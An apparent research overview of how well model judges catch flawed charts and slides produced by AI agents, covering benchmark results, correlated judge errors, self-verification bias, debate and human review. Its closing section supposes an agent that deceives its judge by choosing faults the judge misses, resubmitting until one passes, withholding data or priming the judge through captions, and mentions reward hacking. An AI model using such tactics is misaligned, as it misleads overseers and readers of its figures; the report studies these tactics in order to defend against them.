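| Rendered image | Ask a model, without showing it the caption, when the lines cross | A chart that gives a different impression from its data |
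| A person's judgment | Decide whether the order file covers the right sales | Missing online orders, cancelled orders counted as sales |
| A person's judgment | Decide whether the axis range and the caption are fair | Exaggerated change, true but misleading claim |

The checks on the data and code come first because they take little compute and give exact results. The program should calculate the totals from the original orders rather than reuse the agent's calculation, or it may repeat the agent's mistakes. *RealChart2Code* (2026) applies a similar principle to human-written plotting code by having a reviewer who didn't write it check that each chart represents the data correctly.

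With only a screenshot, the model would have to read all 24 values from the lines, with a chance of error at each one.

The model's questions about the image should be specific, and it should be able to crop and enlarge the relevant area. Even so, the program's answer about August deserves more trust than the model's. When Zhang and colleagues told models which figure in a paper to examine, the models often found the right part of the figure but misidentified which relation was wrong.

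If the agent changes the chart in response to any of these checks, the program should repeat all the checks on the data and code before a model looks at the new image. As in AMSchem, this prevents a cosmetic repair, such as moving the legend, from also changing the data.

A chart can pass every automatic check and still need a person to review it. Suppose the old shop sold 880 cakes in August and the new one sold 910, but 120 of the new shop's cakes were for a single wedding. A caption saying that the new shop overtook the old one in August would be correct, but without the wedding order the new shop would have sold 790 cakes and stayed behind.

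*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that draws a chart for each statistical finding and looks for features that could make the finding misleading, such as one extreme value. The system then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders the original interpretation. Its reports received high scores, but GPT-5.1 both helped write and graded them. Fu and colleagues still recommend expert review when a decision has serious consequences.

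For the bakery, a program could flag the wedding order by recalculating August revenue without each shop's largest sale. Whether the caption should mention the order depends on what the owner wants to know. The order belongs in a report of total revenue, but it is little evidence of whether the new shop has become more popular with everyday customers.

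## What does this mean for overseeing agents that produce figures?

People can use model judges to find the figures most likely to be wrong, but the judges accept too many flawed figures to replace human review where errors matter. Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to fail on the same images. Researchers have measured this overlap on photographs and medical images but apparently not on charts or diagrams. The benchmarks also don't test agents that try to get flawed figures past the judge.

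### What agents leave for a checker

AI agents now write whole research papers, slide decks and reports, including the figures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate part or all of a research project. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace records what the agent did.

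Without these records, a checker may be unable to regenerate the numbers behind a plot. It also can't tell whether the agent ran an experiment 20 times and plotted only the best result. A chart of that best result would match its data, so a judge that saw only the chart and the data would have no reason to reject it.

Some judges collect evidence themselves by running code, opening files or searching the web. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mainly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, so they may understate the value of rerunning the code behind a figure, though a judge can rerun only what the agent has kept.

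### How researchers check agents' slides

Two benchmarks show how such checks work on diagrams. In both, an agent gets an image of a figure from a research paper and must rebuild it as an editable PowerPoint slide. The judge can therefore compare the slide with the original, which it couldn't do if the agent had designed a new figure.

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rebuild 1,000 figures as slides in ten configurations. A program with fixed rules tested whether each of the 10,000 resulting files opened, contained exactly one slide and could be displayed. Every file passed, so this test did not separate good slides from bad ones. Two model judges from different families, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, then scored every slide out of 100, three times each. Finally, people compared pairs of slides without knowing which configuration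 had made them.

The judges ranked the agents well. GPT-5.4's average scores for the ten configurations correlated at 0.958 with the ranking from people's choices, and Qwen put the configurations in almost the same order. But Qwen gave much higher scores. With a pass mark of 80, the average slide would fail in all ten configurations under GPT-5.4's scores but pass in six under Qwen's.

Judging individual slides was harder. When a person preferred one of two slides, GPT-5.4 had given that slide the higher score 72% of the time. Its reliability depended on how far apart the two scores were:

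| Gap between GPT-5.4's two scores | Comparisons | GPT-5.4 agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

Two people agreed only 59% of the time, so many of these choices were probably close or partly a matter of taste.

One slide by GPT-5.5 reproduced the blocks, colours and layout of the original but reversed nearly every arrow. GPT-5.4 gave it 22 out of 25 for editability and 10 out of 30 for structure. The low structure score reveals the problem, but a supervisor who saw only the total might miss it.

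The way an agent builds a slide also affects how easily anyone can check it. PowerPoint can store an arrow as a *connector*, an object that can record which shapes it joins. When agents used a specialised slide-making workflow, 92% to 100% of their slides had no connectors, depending on the configuration. Without connectors, a program can't read directly from the file which shapes the arrows join, so the checker has to follow the arrows in the image, which models often do badly. People still preferred the slides made with the specialised workflow for four of the five pairings of model and software. A developer who chose agents by the look of their slides could therefore end up with slides that are harder to check.

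*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on 500 flow diagrams. A slide scored zero if it had a missing step, an arrow with the wrong direction or endpoint, or a label error that changed the meaning. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, examined each slide three times, and the majority verdict counted. It passed 32% of 18,000 slides by ten models. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 80.8% of its slides passing at its "high" reasoning setting.

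Three people independently checked 200 of the slides:

| | Most people pass | Most people reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 53 | 12 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 120 |

The judge therefore passed 78% of the acceptable slides (its recall) and rejected 91% of the flawed ones (its specificity), but 12 of the 65 slides it passed, or 18%, were flawed according to the human majority. Running the judge again wouldn't have fixed this. A second set of three rounds gave the same verdict on 192 of the 200 slides, so at least 19 of the judge's 27 mistakes recurred.

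Some studies use model scores without testing whether people agree with them. *Do You Miss the Nights We Spent Crafting Figures?* (2026), for example, used a model to score 371 figures from research papers three times each.

### A thousand charts

Suppose an agent draws 1,000 charts, of which 100 are flawed, and a person examines only those that a judge rejects. The table shows the results for a lenient judge and a strict one, using error rates that Wu and colleagues measured on ChartJudgeBench. The lenient judge has Gemini-3-Pro's error rates on edited charts, and the strict judge has GPT-5.2's on reproduced charts. Because the tasks differ, the table is not a comparison of the two models.

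| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.1% | 64.7% |
| Specificity | 64.0% | 83.7% |
| Correct charts accepted | 856 | 582 |
| Flawed charts accepted | 36 | 16 |
| Correct charts rejected | 44 | 318 |
| Flawed charts rejected | 64 | 84 |
| Charts for a person to examine | 108 | 402 |

If each chart takes five minutes to examine, the lenient judge creates nine hours of work and the strict one about 34. Examining all 1,000 charts would take 83 hours. The strict judge catches 20 more flawed charts, but the person has to examine 294 more charts to find them, or about 74 minutes for each additional flawed chart. That time is worth spending on charts that show drug doses, but not on ones that illustrate a newsletter.

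The lenient judge still does much better than random selection. Of the 108 charts it rejects, 64 are flawed, whereas 108 charts chosen at random would include about 11 that are flawed.

Real error rates will depend on which mistakes the agent makes. An agent that mostly leaves out whole data series might be easier to catch than one that mostly gets single values slightly wrong.

PPTBench hints that the judge's recall varies between agents. With a recall of 78%, the judge would pass only 78% of an agent's slides even if all of them were correct, yet it passed 80.8% of GPT-6 Astra's. The recall figure comes from only 68 correct slides, so the difference could be chance. Astra's correct slides could also be easier to recognise.

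A supervisor can estimate how many faults get through by having someone also examine a random sample of the accepted charts. A sample of 100 from the 892 charts the lenient judge accepted would contain about four flawed ones. This catches few of the faults, but it shows whether the assumed rates are roughly right.

### When two judges miss the same chart

The supervisor could also add a second judge and accept a chart only if both accept it. If each judge misses 36% of flawed charts and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.36 × 0.36, or 13%. If they miss exactly the same charts, the rate stays at 36%. For cases in between,

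share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each judge misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among 17 open vision-language models answering questions about images, mostly everyday photographs. On the main set of questions, the correlation averaged 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. If misses on flawed charts were equally correlated, two judges from the same family would both miss 28% of those charts, and two from different families would both miss 25%. A second judge from the same family would therefore help about a third as much as one whose errors were independent, and a second judge from a different family about half as much.

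The second judge also adds false alarms. If the two judges' false alarms were independent, the number of wrongly rejected charts would rise from 44 with the lenient judge alone to about 86 with both.

Larger panels have the same problem. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did at least about as well as the whole panel.

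Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company make more strongly correlated errors. It found the same for larger models, so better judges may not be more independent.

Models that fail on the same image tend to fail for the same reason. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 sorted models' wrong answers into failure types. When two models both got a question wrong, GPT-5 assigned their answers to the same type 71% to 76% of the time. If that holds for charts, a second judge asked to explain its verdict may just repeat the first judge's mistake in different words.

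### When the checker shares the producer's mistakes

The same problem can arise between the model that draws a figure and the model that checks it. The closest evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

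To find out whether the models were just lenient, the researchers also had each one judge the others' wrong answers, without revealing where they came from. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At the lowest ratio, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own.

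Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem, because models answering the question again from scratch repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A narrower question worked better. Suppose a model has read the bakery's third bar as 35 and a second attempt gives 53. Jin and colleagues' method would turn that disagreement into a neutral question, such as whether the bar ends above or below the gridline at 45. The model answers it from the image without seeing either number, and that observation determines whether the original answer stands. Across the models and datasets, this lowered the rate of false accepts by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

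These percentages may not apply to charts. Five of the six models accepted wrong answers less often on general images than on medical ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points, and all six are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have run the same test on charts or diagrams. In ReFigBench, GPT-5.4 judged slides by GPT-5.5, a model from the same developer. The other judge, Qwen, produced a similar ranking, so favouritism probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead, but both judges could still have missed the same wrong arrows.

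An agent's statement that it has checked its own figure is weak evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their finished solutions more than 99% of the time, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But many wrong solutions passed the check, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected.

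### Debate and critique

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge can recognise the better argument even if it couldn't find the fault alone. Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Debating for Better Reasoning* with pairs of 7-billion-parameter vision-language models that disagreed about an image. The judge was a text-only model that read their descriptions of the image and two rounds of argument.

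The judge was right more often than the debaters had been. On the disputed questions, the strongest debater, Qwen2.5-VL, had been right 55.0% of the time, and the judge was right in 60.5% of the debates that involved it. The weakest debater had been right 30.7% of the time, and the judge was right in 59.3% of its debates. The judge had 32 billion parameters, so it was weaker than the debaters only in that it couldn't see the image.

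An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found no significant benefit from debate on questions with images. Judges did significantly worse when they heard from only one adviser. Neither study asked the judge whether a chart was correct, and both used models rather than people as judges. Debate also depends on disagreement, so it can't expose a fault that both debaters overlook.

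For people, the better evidence comes from text. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of checking 1,918 factual sentences written by an AI model. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, however, people scored 71.3% and the checker 60.5%. Using people's judgments for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

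People's accuracy rose to 91.3% when they also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Showing the AI's labels, explanations and confidence led people to rely on it too much. For a sales chart, the equivalent evidence might be an enlarged view of one bar next to its row in the data table, with no opinion on whether they match.

But as the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

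### Sorting work and lowering vigilance

A judge that is less reliable than a person can still be worth using, because people can't inspect everything. If a company would otherwise publish its agent's 1,000 charts unchecked, the lenient judge and nine hours of human work would reduce the number of flawed charts from 100 to 36, assuming the person catches every fault in the charts the judge rejects.

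A judge's approval can make people less careful, especially when it comes with a fluent explanation. Judges have described charts with wrong data as close matches, and a reader in a hurry has little reason to doubt such a statement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions that the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI had answered wrongly, where people most needed help, the assistance didn't significantly improve their accuracy, though it didn't clearly reduce it either.

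Whether a judge helps depends largely on what people did before. Suppose a reviewer used to examine all 1,000 charts and catch 90% of the faults, which left ten flawed charts. If the reviewer now examines only the charts that the lenient judge rejects, at least 36 remain. If the reviewer still examines every chart but sees the judge's verdict first, the result depends on how carefully they look at the approved ones. Even if they catch every fault in the rejected charts, the number that gets through is

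36 × (1 − share of faults caught in approved charts)

This exceeds the original ten if the share falls below 72%, so a drop from 90% to 70% would make the judge harmful. No study here measures how much vigilance drops when people review charts, but a supervisor could measure it by adding charts with known faults to the approved pile and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Both arguments are sound but apply to different situations. Judges are most useful for figures that nobody would otherwise examine. Where people already check carefully, it is safer to have them decide before they see the judge's verdict, or to show them the evidence without the verdict.

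Sending only the uncertain cases to people, as Jain and colleagues did, requires a judge that is less confident when it is wrong. They measured their checker's confidence as the share of up to 50 runs that gave the same answer. The same measure might work poorly for figures, because the PPTBench judge repeated most of its mistakes when it was run again.

### An agent that wants the figure to pass

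The faults in these benchmarks are honest mistakes or ones that researchers inserted. An agent with a reason to mislead could choose its faults. Suppose sales have fallen, but the agent earns a reward for reporting that they have risen. A judge that rejects 84% of flawed charts may still miss nearly every chart with one particular kind of fault, so the agent could mislead it by using only that kind.

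It could also keep trying. If the lenient judge has a 36% chance of accepting each flawed version, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is

1 − 0.64⁵ = 89%

The agent could also make checking harder, for instance by supplying a picture without its data or by stating in the caption what the judge should expect to see. Reward hacking can produce similar results without intent to deceive.

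ReFigBench has a rule against one crude trick, pasting the original image into the slide instead of rebuilding it. The rule applied to only two of the 10,000 slides, which suggests that the agents rarely took this shortcut. However, they had no particular reason to deceive anyone.

Recalculating a chart from the original data works for both accidental and deliberate faults, as long as the agent can't alter the data or the program that does the check. Supervisors can also limit resubmissions and keep every rejected version, so that a person can see if an agent has tried five versions of the same chart. To measure how well a judge resists deception, researchers could instruct a capable model to get flawed charts past it and count how many the judge accepts. The judge's specificity in this test could be far below the 64% or 84% it achieves on ordinary faults.
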